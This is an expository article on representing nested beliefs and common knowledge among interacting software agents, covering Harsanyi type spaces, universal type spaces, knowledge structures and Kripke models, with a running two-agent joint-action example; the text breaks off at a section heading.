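# Finite representations of higher-order beliefs in multi-agent AI systems

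## Nested beliefs and common knowledge

When two agents have to act together, each agent's best choice depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other believes. Each agent therefore needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. This nesting has no natural end, because the other agent's choice also depends on its beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on. No computer or person can store an infinite list of increasingly complicated beliefs, so every practical model replaces the list with a finite representation, which may or may not predict the same behaviour as the full list.

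The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces the idea of common knowledge to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they know what behaviour to expect from one another. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each wants to go where the other will go, but the other will go where they expect the first to go, and so on without end. Morris Friedell wrote down a mathematical version in a 1967 technical report, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*.

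### Beliefs about beliefs

Two software agents, A and B, work from the same queue of tasks, each of which is either live or cancelled. A's first-order belief is about the task itself, for example that it is probably live. A's second-order belief is about B's first-order belief, for example that B probably thinks the task is live. A's third-order belief is about B's second-order belief, for example that B probably thinks that A thinks the task is live. The order of a belief is the number of nested layers, and an agent's belief hierarchy is the list of its beliefs of every order.

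An agent can have correct beliefs at one order and incorrect beliefs at the next. *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) describes a betting game in which players make such an error. All players see a public record of past outcomes, one player privately holds a longer record, and the others do not suspect that anyone knows more. Each player works out an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) of the game as that player perceives it. Because the perceived games differ, the resulting behaviour need not be an equilibrium of any single game.

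*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses a card game to illustrate nested knowledge. If player b knows player a's strategy, b can infer from a's move that b holds a card of rank 1. But the move is safe for a only if a also knows that b will draw this inference.

### The hierarchy in numbers

Game theorists call the facts on which payoffs depend the "state of nature". Here there are two states, "live" and "cancelled", and Θ denotes the pair. The probability of "live" fixes a distribution over the two states, so a first-order belief is a point in [0,1]. Suppose A has read a log that is usually right and assigns probability 0.9 to "live".

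A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of a state and a number between 0 and 1 that represents B's belief about the state. Pairs are necessary because B's belief may be correlated with the state. Suppose the scheduler sends B a confirmation whenever a task is live. If A thinks the link to B is reliable, A expects B to know whether the task is live. If A thinks the link is unreliable, A allows for the possibility that B has heard nothing and assigns probability 0.5 to the task being live.

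| State | B's probability of "live" | A's belief, reliable link | A's belief, patchy link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Live | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cancelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

A third-order belief is a distribution over triples: a state, B's number, and a whole second-order belief of B's, which is itself a column like the ones in the table. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, sets out the standard construction in lecture slides. Write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over X. Then

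X₀ = Θ, X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀), X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), and in general Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁).

A belief of order k is an element of Δ(Xₖ₋₁), and the hierarchy is the sequence (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …), with one belief for each order.

The number of possible beliefs grows very fast with each order, even when probabilities are rounded. Suppose there are two possible states and agents may only use probabilities in steps of a tenth. There are then 11 possible first-order beliefs. A second-order belief assigns probabilities to the 22 pairs of a state and a first-order belief, which it can do in 44,352,165 ways. At the third order the count is around 10⁷³. Without rounding, there is already a continuum of first-order beliefs, and a second-order belief is a distribution over that continuum.

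The list is not complete at any finite order. A's first-order belief of 0.9 is consistent with both columns of the table, so it does not determine A's second-order belief. Similarly, B's beliefs below order k do not determine B's belief of order k, so A can hold many different beliefs about it, each of which is a different belief of order k+1 for A. Stopping at order k therefore means making an assumption about every higher order. Even the infinite list may be too short for some purposes. *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (1999) examines whether a countable hierarchy suffices for "interesting" sets of events, and the answer depends on what counts as interesting.

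A higher-order belief does determine the lower-order ones, but not the reverse. In the patchy column, the two "live" rows add up to 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which matches A's first-order belief. If A's first-order belief were 0.7, A would be giving two probabilities to the same event, which coherence rules out. Manea's MIT lecture slides, *Bayesian Games*, describe coherence as the requirement that "different levels of beliefs should not contradict one another". Formally, for every k ≥ 2, summing the belief of order k over its top layer must give the belief of order k−1.

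Coherence in this sense restricts only the agent's own list. A could have a coherent hierarchy and still put some probability on B having a contradictory one. The usual theory also rules this out by requiring A to be certain that B's hierarchy is coherent, certain that B is certain that A's is, and so on. This condition, which Oyama calls common certainty of coherency, is itself infinitely nested.

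### Knowledge and common knowledge

Logicians and computer scientists often describe the same nesting with knowledge in place of probability. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) require that an agent's knowledge depend only on its local history, meaning what it started with and what it has observed since. They also require that whatever an agent knows be true.

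Probabilistic belief can be false. A can put probability 1 on "live" when someone cancelled the task a second ago. Probabilistic belief also comes in degrees, whereas an agent either knows a fact or does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dropping the truth requirement and keeping the other usual axioms of knowledge gives a formal account of belief. Lewis was analysing belief, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because nothing guarantees that the shared belief is knowledge, or even true. Probabilistic belief seems the safer description for software agents that read stale logs and unreliable messages, though the definitions are easiest to state for knowledge.

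Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ". E²φ means that everyone knows Eφ, and Eᵏφ repeats "everyone knows that" k times. A fact φ is common knowledge, written Cφ, when Eᵏφ holds for every k. Each level is a stronger condition than the one before. For two agents, A and B, E² of "the task is live" combines four statements: A knows that B knows it, B knows that A knows it, A knows that A knows it, and B knows that B knows it. E¹⁰ combines 1,024 statements, one for each sequence of ten names.

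The muddy children puzzle, which Halpern and Moses take from the logician Jon Barwise, is the standard example showing that high orders of belief can matter. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead but its own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that he or she is muddy. If k children are muddy, everyone says no for the first k−1 rounds, and in round k the muddy children say yes.

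Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Before the announcement, each can see the other's muddy forehead, so both know that somebody is muddy, and E holds. But Alice can't rule out that she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. She therefore doesn't know that Bob knows somebody is muddy, so E² fails. After the public announcement, Alice can infer from Bob's "no" in the first round that he sees a muddy forehead, which must be hers. Without the announcement, Bob would say "no" whether Alice was muddy or clean, so repeating the question would never help. In general, with k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹ holds before the father speaks but Eᵏ does not, and the children need Eᵏ to succeed.

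The announcement works because it is public. If the father had told each child the same thing privately, without the others noticing, nothing would have changed. Halpern and Moses say a group can come to have common knowledge by witnessing an event together, as the children do, or by belonging to a community whose members all know certain things, as licensed drivers know what a red light means. In a computer system, the equivalent of belonging to such a community is having designers put the same information into every processor before it joins. If all processors base what they know on one common memory, all the levels from E to C are equivalent. If each has its own memory and they communicate over a network, the levels are distinct, and a chain of messages that might get lost never produces C.

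Groups of language-model agents mix these arrangements. In the coordination experiments of *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), every agent receives a system prompt containing the full payoff matrix and communicates only through a public transcript. The prompt resembles community membership, and the transcript resembles a common memory. But identical prompts ensure only that every agent has the payoffs. Common knowledge also requires that each agent can tell that the others have the same prompt, and that the others can tell this too.

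How far such agents build shared knowledge is an open question. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, point out that most studies of theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs to others) test whether a single agent can infer another's belief, and that researchers know much less about how a group might form common knowledge. They propose a framework and a key-and-door coordination task for studying this.

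### The joint-action game

Studying how the orders of belief affect behaviour requires a game. A Bayesian game lists the players, their actions, the states of nature, the payoffs for every combination of state and actions, and a set of types for each player. A type is a compact label that represents the player's beliefs. An action is a best reply to a belief if no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief.

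*Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) uses a small investment game that fits A and B if "invest" is read as "act on the task" and "not invest" as "wait". A's payoffs are as follows, and B's mirror them.

| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Task live, A acts | 1 | −2 |
| Task live, A waits | 0 | 0 |
| Task cancelled, A acts | −2 | −2 |
| Task cancelled, A waits | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A is certain that the task is live and thinks B will act with probability p. Acting has an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2, and waiting gives 0. So acting is a best reply only if p is at least 2/3. If p is 1/2, for example, acting loses half a point on average.

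If A is unsure about the task, the same sum applies with p replaced by q, the probability that the task is live and B acts. The threshold is again 2/3, so an agent whose first-order belief is below 2/3 never acts, whatever it expects its partner to do.

A assigns probability 0.9 to "live". If the link is patchy, A thinks there is a 0.4 chance that B assigns only 0.5 to "live", in which case B will wait. So q is at most 0.6, acting has an expected payoff of at most −0.2, and A waits despite being fairly sure that the task is live. If the link is reliable, q can be as high as 0.9, which gives acting an expected payoff of 0.7. A's first-order belief is the same in both cases, so its choice depends on its second-order belief.

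The reliable link does not determine whether the agents act, either. Even if B is certain the task is live, it will act only if it assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to A's acting. If A thinks that B is certain about the task but believes A assigns only 0.5 to the task being live, then A expects B to wait and waits too. A's third-order belief then overrides a favourable second-order one, and a fourth-order belief could override a favourable third-order one in the same way.

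When the agents have common knowledge that the task is live, no such doubt remains at any order, and two outcomes are stable. In one, both agents act and get 1 each. In the other, both wait and get 0, since neither gains by acting alone. Common knowledge makes joint action possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

A designer who wants to predict what A and B will do cannot write down either hierarchy in full. Economists have the same difficulty. Dekel and colleagues observe that applied researchers work with much smaller pieces of the space of all hierarchies, and they ask whether these pieces can approximate the predictions of the full space. The designer likewise needs to know what finite object can replace the hierarchy and which predictions about behaviour, such as whether A and B act on a live task, the replacement preserves.

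## Harsanyi type spaces

In a three-part article of 1967–68, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to store a belief hierarchy without writing it out. He gave each agent a set of types, and each type a single probability distribution over the states of nature and the other agents' types. Each of agent B's types has its own distribution, so agent A's belief about B's type is also a belief about what B believes, about what B believes A believes, and so on.

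Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, call a type space an implicit description of beliefs and the full hierarchy an explicit one. The explicit description is built only from the states of nature, so it shows which beliefs are possible, but it is too complicated to calculate with. By contrast, each type has a single probability distribution, which an agent can use to compute expected payoffs as in a one-person decision.

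For two agents A and B, a type space consists of a set of types T_A for A, a set of types T_B for B, and a belief for each type. The belief β(t) of a type t in T_A is an element of Δ(Θ × T_B), and the belief of a type in T_B is an element of Δ(Θ × T_A). Each agent is certain of its own type. With n states in Θ and m types per agent, the model contains 2nm² probabilities.

To recover the first-order belief of a type t, add up its probabilities for each state and ignore the partner's type. For the second-order belief, replace each partner type with that type's first-order belief. In general, if δₖ(t) is the belief of order k, then

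δₖ₊₁(t)(s, x) = the sum of β(t)(s, u) over all partner types u whose first k beliefs are x.

We can calculate beliefs of any order even though A's types refer to B's types and B's types refer back to A's, because calculating order k+1 for one agent requires only orders up to k for the other. The resulting hierarchy is automatically coherent, since every order summarises the same distribution in more or less detail.

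### An example with two signals

Suppose a task is equally likely to be live or cancelled. Agents A and B read separate logs. Each log is correct with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent. An agent is a high type if its log reads "live" and a low type if it reads "cancelled".

By Bayes' rule, a high type assigns probability 0.8 to "live". If the task is live, the partner's log also reads "live" with probability 0.8, so the high type assigns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the task being live and the partner being high. The same reasoning gives the other entries.

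| | Live, partner high | Live, partner low | Cancelled, partner high | Cancelled, partner low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High type | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Low type | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

These two rows describe both agents, and they contain every order of belief. Take A's high type:

- Its first-order belief is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 for "live". A low type's is 0.2.
- Its second-order belief comes from replacing "partner high" with "B assigns 0.8 to live" and "partner low" with "B assigns 0.2 to live". It therefore assigns 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 to B also holding 0.8.
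- Its third-order belief comes from replacing each of B's types with that type's first two beliefs. B's high type assigns 0.68 to A holding 0.8, and B's low type assigns 0.32 to it. So A assigns 0.68 to the first of these possibilities and 0.32 to the second.

The four numbers in the row stay the same at every order, and only the descriptions attached to them get longer.

Averages change with the order of belief. A's high type assigns 0.8 to "live" and expects B to assign 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608 on average. Its expectation of B's expectation of A's probability is about 0.539. Each further step moves the average closer to 0.5, the probability before anyone read a log.

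The table is also enough to solve the joint-action game. A low type assigns only 0.2 to "live", which is below the threshold of 2/3, so it never acts. A high type can therefore assign at most 0.64 to the task being live and the partner acting. Its expected payoff from acting is at most 3 × 0.64 − 2 = −0.08, so it waits too. Both agents wait even when both logs read "live". If the logs were right with probability 0.9, the high type's maximum probability would be 0.81 and its expected payoff 0.43, so acting on a "live" reading would be an equilibrium, as would both agents always waiting. Acting on a "live" reading is an equilibrium when the logs' accuracy is at least the square root of 2/3, about 0.816.

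### From hierarchies back to types

Every type generates a coherent hierarchy. If some coherent hierarchies did not come from any type, a modeller who used type spaces would leave out beliefs an agent could have.

Going from a hierarchy to a type is difficult because a type requires a probability distribution over B's complete hierarchies, which include all orders of belief. A's hierarchy gives probabilities to events that each involve finitely many orders, such as "the task is live and B's third-order belief is such-and-such". The distribution must also be countably additive, meaning that for any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

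In *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, Mertens and Zamir (1985) solved the problem for compact sets of states, such as finite sets and closed intervals of numbers. Compactness lets them apply Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which builds a distribution over infinite sequences from matching distributions over finite ones. Each coherent hierarchy of A then determines exactly one distribution over the states and B's coherent hierarchies. With these distributions as beliefs, the set of all coherent hierarchies is itself a type space.

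It is also the universal type space, because every type space with the same agents and states has exactly one belief-preserving map, called a type morphism, into it. In the two-signal example, this map sends each of the four types (two for A and two for B) to the hierarchy that it generates. Heifetz and Samet show that the universal type space is unique up to relabelling. If there were two, mapping the first into the second and back would give a type morphism from the first to itself. The only such morphism is the identity, so the two spaces must be copies of each other.

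*Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1993) gives a more elementary construction that works for any complete separable metric space of states, such as a finite set or the real line. It shows that a coherent hierarchy determines a belief about the other agents' hierarchies. Common knowledge of coherency, the condition described earlier, then closes the model, so that each agent's beliefs are only about states and hierarchies in the model.

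Both constructions apply to A and B, whose tasks are either live or cancelled, so types can represent every hierarchy that satisfies these conditions. However, no finite type space contains all of these hierarchies. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (Zhou, 2014) studies a language with finitely many basic facts and finitely many permitted probability levels. In this language, a single agent has only finitely many possible complete descriptions of belief, because it is certain of its own degrees of belief and its beliefs about them add nothing new. With two agents, there are as many descriptions as there are real numbers. Mertens and Zamir prove that models with finitely many states of the world can approximate any such game, but this does not establish whether the approximation predicts similar behaviour, which is discussed later.

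### Hierarchies that may not be types

Both constructions rely on a notion of closeness between states. Heifetz and Samet assumed only a measurable space, a set together with a list of the events that can have probabilities. They collected every hierarchy that some type in some type space generates, instead of starting with the coherent hierarchies and looking for their types. Each collected hierarchy inherits a countably additive distribution from the type that generated it. They showed that this distribution is the same whichever generating type is chosen, and that the collection is a universal type space.

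In a companion paper, *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) show that this collection can leave out some coherent hierarchies. They adapt an example by Andersen and Jessen. Take a shrinking sequence of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ …, such that no number belongs to all of them, but any measurable subset of the interval that contains one of them has length 1. For every finite n, there is a distribution that draws a number x at random from the nth set and repeats it n times, as (x, x, …, x). These distributions agree with one another. But an infinite sequence of repetitions would need an x that belongs to every set, and none exists.

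Heifetz and Samet turn the sequences into beliefs by reading the first entry as the true state, the second as the state B is certain of, the third as the state B is certain that A is certain of, and so on. A's beliefs about these entries form a hierarchy that is coherent at every finite order but has no countably additive extension. Every entry has to come from the same set of states, but the sets in the older example differ, so Heifetz and Samet use the product A₀ × A₁ × A₂ × … as the set of states.

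The universal type space can still be constructed from the coherent hierarchies. The construction first removes those with no countably additive extension. It then repeatedly removes those whose extension does not assign probability 1 to the other agents' remaining hierarchies, continuing past infinitely many rounds if necessary, until a round removes nothing.

Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, claims the opposite, also without any notion of closeness. His proof uses a different extension theorem, and the intuition is that agents learn nothing new about the world by thinking through their own higher-order beliefs. He says the two results are compatible because Heifetz and Samet's example isn't a hierarchy under his definition, which requires each belief to be a distribution over a particular collection of events. He argues that the set of matching pairs (x, x) in their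 example is not one of those events.

However, Pintér checks this on a simplified version of the example, with the interval from 0 to 1 as the set of states. Heifetz and Samet used the larger product space so that all the entries would come from one set, which makes the matching pairs a legitimate event. Pintér also objects that they change the order of the factors in a long product. Changing the order normally only relabels the coordinates, so it is not clear that this invalidates the example. If the original example does satisfy Pintér's definition, the two theorems contradict each other and one of the proofs is wrong. Corvinus University's repository lists Pintér's article as an unpublished working paper, while Heifetz and Samet's appeared in a journal. It seems safer to assume that some coherent hierarchies on very general state spaces are not types. The dispute does not affect models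 with finitely many states.

### Types that encode the same hierarchy

A type space can contain several types with the same hierarchy. *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?* (Perea and Kets, 2015) gives a procedure for finding them without writing out any hierarchy. The procedure starts with all of an agent's types in one group. Each round keeps two types together only if they assign the same probability to every combination of a state and a group of the other agent's types from the previous round. The procedure stops when a round changes nothing.

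Their example has two agents with three types each. The first agent is unsure whether c or d holds, and the second is unsure whether e or f holds.

| Type | Belief |
|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/2 on (c, b₁), 1/2 on (d, b₂) |
| a₂ | 1/6 on (c, b₁), 1/3 on (c, b₃), 1/2 on (d, b₂) |
| a₃ | 1/2 on (c, b₂), 1/2 on (d, b₃) |
| b₁ | 1/4 on (e, a₁), 1/2 on (e, a₂), 1/4 on (f, a₃) |
| b₂ | 1/8 on (e, a₁), 1/8 on (e, a₂), 3/4 on (f, a₃) |
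| b₃ | 3/8 on (e, a₁), 3/8 on (e, a₂), 1/4 on (f, a₃) |

In round 1, only the probabilities of the states matter. All three of the first agent's types assign 1/2 to c, so they stay together. Types b₁ and b₃ assign 3/4 to e, while b₂ assigns 1/4, so b₂ splits off. In round 2, a₁ and a₂ both assign 1/2 to "c and the other agent is b₁ or b₃", but a₃ assigns 0 to it and splits off. In round 3, b₁ and b₃ both assign 3/4 to "e and the other agent is a₁ or a₂" and 1/4 to "f and the other agent is a₃", so they stay together and the procedure stops.

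Types a₁ and a₂ therefore have the same hierarchy, as do b₁ and b₃. Merging each pair leaves two types per agent. The type formed from a₁ and a₂ assigns probability 1/2 to c together with the type formed from b₁ and b₃, and 1/2 to d together with b₂.

After round n, each group contains exactly the types that have the same beliefs up to order n. Perea and Kets show that the procedure ends after at most N rounds, where N is the total number of types. So checking the first N orders is enough to establish that two types in a finite type space agree at every order. A larger model may require more rounds because its types may agree up to a higher order before they differ. To compare types from two models, a modeller can pool the models and run the same procedure.

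Merging preserves every belief about the states and about other agents' beliefs, and some predictions depend only on these beliefs. One example is interim correlated rationalizability (ICR), the set of actions that remain after repeatedly removing those that are not a best reply to any belief about the others' remaining actions. De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, proves a similar result for a form of cautious rationality: two type structures that generate the same set of hierarchies have the same implications for behaviour.

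Merging types with identical hierarchies can change equilibrium predictions. Suppose A and B have common knowledge that a task is live, and both see a status light that is red or blue at random and has no effect on payoffs. Each agent has a red type and a blue type, with identical hierarchies. In one equilibrium of the joint-action game, red types act and blue types wait. After merging, each agent has only one type, so its strategy can no longer be to act on red and wait on blue. ICR is unaffected because it allows both actions before and after the merger. For a fixed game, a modeller may also be able to merge types whose hierarchies differ, as a later section explains.

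### What a small type space assumes

A type space with only a few types makes strong assumptions about what the agents take for granted. In the two-signal example, A is certain that B's log is right with probability 0.8, certain that B is certain of the same about A's log, and so on at every order. No type has any doubt about the model itself. Heifetz and Samet warn that a fixed type space may "miss" types that exist only in a larger one. A Harsanyi type space also cannot represent an agent that stops reasoning after a few orders, because every Harsanyi type has beliefs of every order. Such agents need a modified type space.

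Leaving a type out of a model can reverse its prediction. In the version where each log is right with probability 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both agents to act on a "live" reading. Suppose a larger model adds a doubting type of B, which thinks that A's log is pure noise. Even after a "live" reading, this type assigns probability at most 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the task being live and A acting, so it waits. If A assigns probability 0.2 to B being a doubter, whatever the logs read, then A assigns at most 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648 to the task being live and B acting. This is below 2/3, so A waits too. Joint action is therefore possible in the smaller model but not in the larger one, even though A's beliefs about the task and the accuracy of the two logs are the same in each.

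Brandenburger and Dekel also discuss in what sense the structure of a model can be common knowledge. Assuming that it is common knowledge restricts little in the universal type space, because a doubt about what the other agent believes is represented by another type. In a small type space, the assumption rules out every doubt that the modeller did not include.

Modellers often add a common prior, a single distribution over the states and all the agents' types from which each type's belief follows by conditioning on that type. In the two-signal example, the common prior assigns 0.32 to the task being live and both agents being high, and 0.08 to the task being live, A being high and B being low. A is high with probability 0.5, so conditioning on A being high means dividing by 0.5, which gives the 0.64 and 0.16 in the table.

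The definition of a type space does not require a common prior. Suppose A has only one type, which assigns probability 0.8 to "live", and B has only one type, which assigns it 0.2. This is a valid type space, in which each agent's opinion is common knowledge. It has no common prior, because conditioning on an agent's only type changes nothing, so the prior would have to assign both 0.8 and 0.2 to "live".

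In many applications, there was no stage before the agents received information, so a prior cannot describe what they believed then. *How to make sense of the common prior assumption under incomplete information* (1999) characterises the assumption using only the agents' belief hierarchies, as ruling out "agreeing to disagree" about any aspect of beliefs. *Consistencies of Beliefs* (2025) treats a type space as a collection of the players' beliefs and interprets a common prior as consistency between them. On either reading, a designer who assumes a common prior for A and B assumes that they cannot know each other's opinions and still disagree. That may be reasonable for two agents that start with the same information and process it in the same way, but it is harder to justify when different developers built them.

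## Knowledge structures and possible-worlds models

Harsanyi types store probabilities, but logicians usually record only which possibilities an agent has not ruled out. Without probabilities, each order of belief has only finitely many possible values. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1991) built a hierarchy of this kind in *A model-theoretic analysis of knowledge* and called it a knowledge structure.

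### Building the levels

Level 0 of a knowledge structure is a truth assignment, which marks each basic fact as true or false. Level 1 gives each agent the set of truth assignments it considers possible. Level 2 gives each agent a set of level-1 worlds, each consisting of a truth assignment and a level-1 set for every agent. Later levels follow the same pattern. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world in the agent's set.

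For agents whose knowledge is always true and who know what they do and do not know, the sets must meet three conditions:

- An agent's set contains the actual world, described up to the level below. This makes its knowledge true.
- In every world in the set, the agent has the same lower-level set that it actually has. It is therefore never unsure about its own knowledge.
- Removing the top level from every world in the set gives exactly the agent's set one level down. This is the counterpart of coherence, and it stops the levels from contradicting one another.

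With two agents, A and B, and the single fact "the task is live", level 0 has two worlds, live and cancelled. At level 1, each agent either knows which of the two holds or considers both possible, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

At level 2, if A knows the task's status, there are two candidate worlds, one in which B also knows it and one in which B does not. A's set must contain the actual world and may contain the other, so A has 2 options. If A does not know the status, there are four candidate worlds, because the task may be live or cancelled and B may or may not know which. A's set must contain the actual world, may contain the other world with the same status, and must contain at least one of the two with the opposite status, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 options. A therefore has 2 + 6 = 8 combinations of a level-1 and a level-2 set for each status of the task, and so does B. Since the task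 has two possible statuses, the total is 2 × 8 × 8 = 128.

Simon (2018), in *Locally finite knowledge structures*, sets out the general rule for extending a world by one level. Applying it twice more gives the last two rows below.

| Level | Number of worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 2³¹, about 2.1 billion |
| 4 | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, a number with 39,457 digits |

As with probabilistic beliefs, the growth comes entirely from adding a second agent. *Knowing the Model* (2016) finds that one agent and one fact give exactly four worlds, however deep the nesting goes. With two or more agents, every level is finite, but the set of complete descriptions across all levels again has the size of the continuum. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) argues that nobody could reasonably claim to know a model of that size.

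Some of these worlds cannot occur in a real system. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi consider two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p about their environment. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, he does not know that it is false. Alice is in this position in eight of the 128 level-2 worlds, and all eight satisfy the three conditions.

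But suppose the robots first observe their environment, then exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he does not know p, and Alice would conclude that p is false. But neither robot had any information about p, and they cannot gain any by talking to each other. So p must be true. Alice can follow this argument too, so she knows p, which contradicts the starting point.

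The state becomes reachable if p is "the line from Alice to Bob is up". Alice sends "hello" and hears nothing back. If the line is up, Bob has received the message and knows that the line is up. If it is down, he can't tell whether it is down or Alice has not written. The state is also reachable if Bob can forget. A designer can therefore discard such worlds only after checking what the agents remember and whether the facts affect their communication. Designers often can't discard them when agents have bounded memory, since remembering every message generally requires unbounded memory.

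### Packing the levels into a loop

A Kripke structure represents higher-order knowledge without listing each level. It consists of a set of worlds, a truth assignment for each world, and for each agent a relation that links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. For the kind of knowledge described above, each agent's relation divides the worlds into separate groups.

Suppose the scheduler sends B a confirmation when a task is live, but the confirmation may get lost. A sees neither the task's status nor B's inbox. Three worlds are enough:

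| World | Task | Confirmation | A considers possible | B considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Live | Received | w₁, w₂, w₃ | w₁ |
| w₂ | Live | Lost | w₁, w₂, w₃ | w₂, w₃ |
| w₃ | Cancelled | Never sent | w₁, w₂, w₃ | w₂, w₃ |

The table contains every level of the knowledge structure at w₁. At level 1, A's set is {live, cancelled} and B's is {live}. At level 2, the description of each of the three worlds includes its level-1 sets, so A's set has three members and B's has one. From level 3 up, the sets stay the same size and only the descriptions of their members get longer. The relations refer back to the same worlds, just as A's types and B's types refer to each other in a type space.

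The order of a belief corresponds to the length of a path through the worlds. *A Model for Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for the statement that Dean does not know whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows about the Watergate burglary. Evaluating the formula means following Dean's relation from the actual world, then Nixon's, then Dean's, then Nixon's again.

As *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) explains, a group has common knowledge of a statement at a world if the statement is true at every world reachable through a chain of the agents' relations, of any length. In a finite structure, a computer can find all of these worlds with a simple search, even though common knowledge has infinitely many layers. In the example, every world is reachable from w₁, so A and B have common knowledge there that A does not know whether the task is live,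 but they do not have common knowledge that it is live.

The table doesn't show how likely each world is. In the joint-action game, if A expects B to act only in w₁, A waits when it assigns w₁ probability 0.6 and acts when it assigns 0.95. Both cases have the same Kripke structure, so a designer can use it to determine what the agents know but not whether they will risk acting.

### Removing duplicate worlds

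Many Kripke structures represent the same hierarchy. For example, suppose A and B can again see the red or blue status light, which is not among the facts of interest. The structure then has six worlds, a red and a blue copy of each of the original three.

Bisimulation contraction merges the copies. Simon's procedure starts by grouping worlds with the same facts. Each round then separates two worlds in the same group if some agent considers a group possible at one world but not at the other. Here, the four live worlds start in one group and the two cancelled worlds in another. The first round separates the copies of w₁ from those of w₂, because B rules out "cancelled" at w₁ but not at w₂. No further splits occur, and merging each group restores the three-world structure. With n worlds, the procedure needs at most n − 1 rounds of splitting. Perea and Kets use the same procedure with probabilities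 instead of sets of possibilities.

Two merged worlds agree on every statement about the facts, what the agents know, and what is common knowledge. If two worlds differ, a single formula can distinguish them. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) restates how to write such a formula for each world and each depth k. At depth 0, the formula lists the facts. At depth k, it adds, for each agent, that every world on the agent's list is possible and that no others are, using the depth k−1 formula to describe each world. Another world satisfies this formula exactly when it agrees with the original world on all statements up to depth k.

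Distributed knowledge, which is what agents would know if they pooled their information, requires a stricter comparison called group bisimulation. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) presents a finite structure and an infinite one that are group bisimilar, so no statement about individual, common or distributed knowledge can show whether a structure is finite. An infinite model may have an exact finite replacement, and contraction is the way to look for one.

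As with merging types, contraction preserves statements about knowledge but removes strategies that depend on the light's colour.

### When common knowledge determines a finite structure

Designers often describe a group of agents by listing the group's common knowledge. Simon examines whether such a list determines the model. For each depth i, he uses a finite canonical structure whose worlds are all the consistent descriptions up to that depth. With two agents and one fact, these are the structures counted above, with 2, 8 and 128 worlds. Each world in a structure has a formula that is true only in that world.

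A set of commonly known statements is finitely generated if common knowledge of finitely many of them implies common knowledge of the rest. Simon proves that if a connected structure has such a set, either the set determines one finite structure or uncountably many structures share it. In the second case, uncountably many of these structures are locally finite, meaning that at every world each agent considers only finitely many worlds possible. In uncountably many others, there are infinitely many places where an agent considers uncountably many worlds possible.

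Adding one statement to the agents' common knowledge can reduce the number of possible structures from uncountably many to one. Suppose A and B have common knowledge only that B knows whether the task is live, and of what follows from this. It remains open whether A knows the task's status, whether B knows if A knows, whether A knows if B knows that, and so on, so uncountably many structures fit. If they also have common knowledge that A does not know the status, only one structure fits. It has two worlds, which B can tell apart but A cannot.

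When the set is not finitely generated and uncountably many structures share it, either all of them or none of them can be locally finite. Simon also shows that if a structure is infinite and no agent in it ever considers more than some fixed number of worlds possible, its common knowledge cannot be finitely generated.

One of his examples uses worlds that are sequences of a's and b's, infinite in both directions. The first player cannot distinguish a sequence from its reflection around position 0, and the second cannot distinguish it from its reflection around the midpoint between positions 0 and 1. Each player considers at most two worlds possible, but one reflection followed by the other shifts the sequence by one place. Reasoning about the other player's reasoning therefore involves sequences shifted by more and more places.

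Simon added a third player with the same information as the second and constructed a game that has equilibria, but no measurable ones. Measurability makes a strategy's expected payoff over the whole space well defined. Every finite version of the game has an ordinary equilibrium, so he concludes that we can learn very little about the original from finite approximations. The example is deliberately extreme, but it rules out any general guarantee that a large enough finite model will have the same kind of equilibrium as the infinite one.

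### Three muddy children

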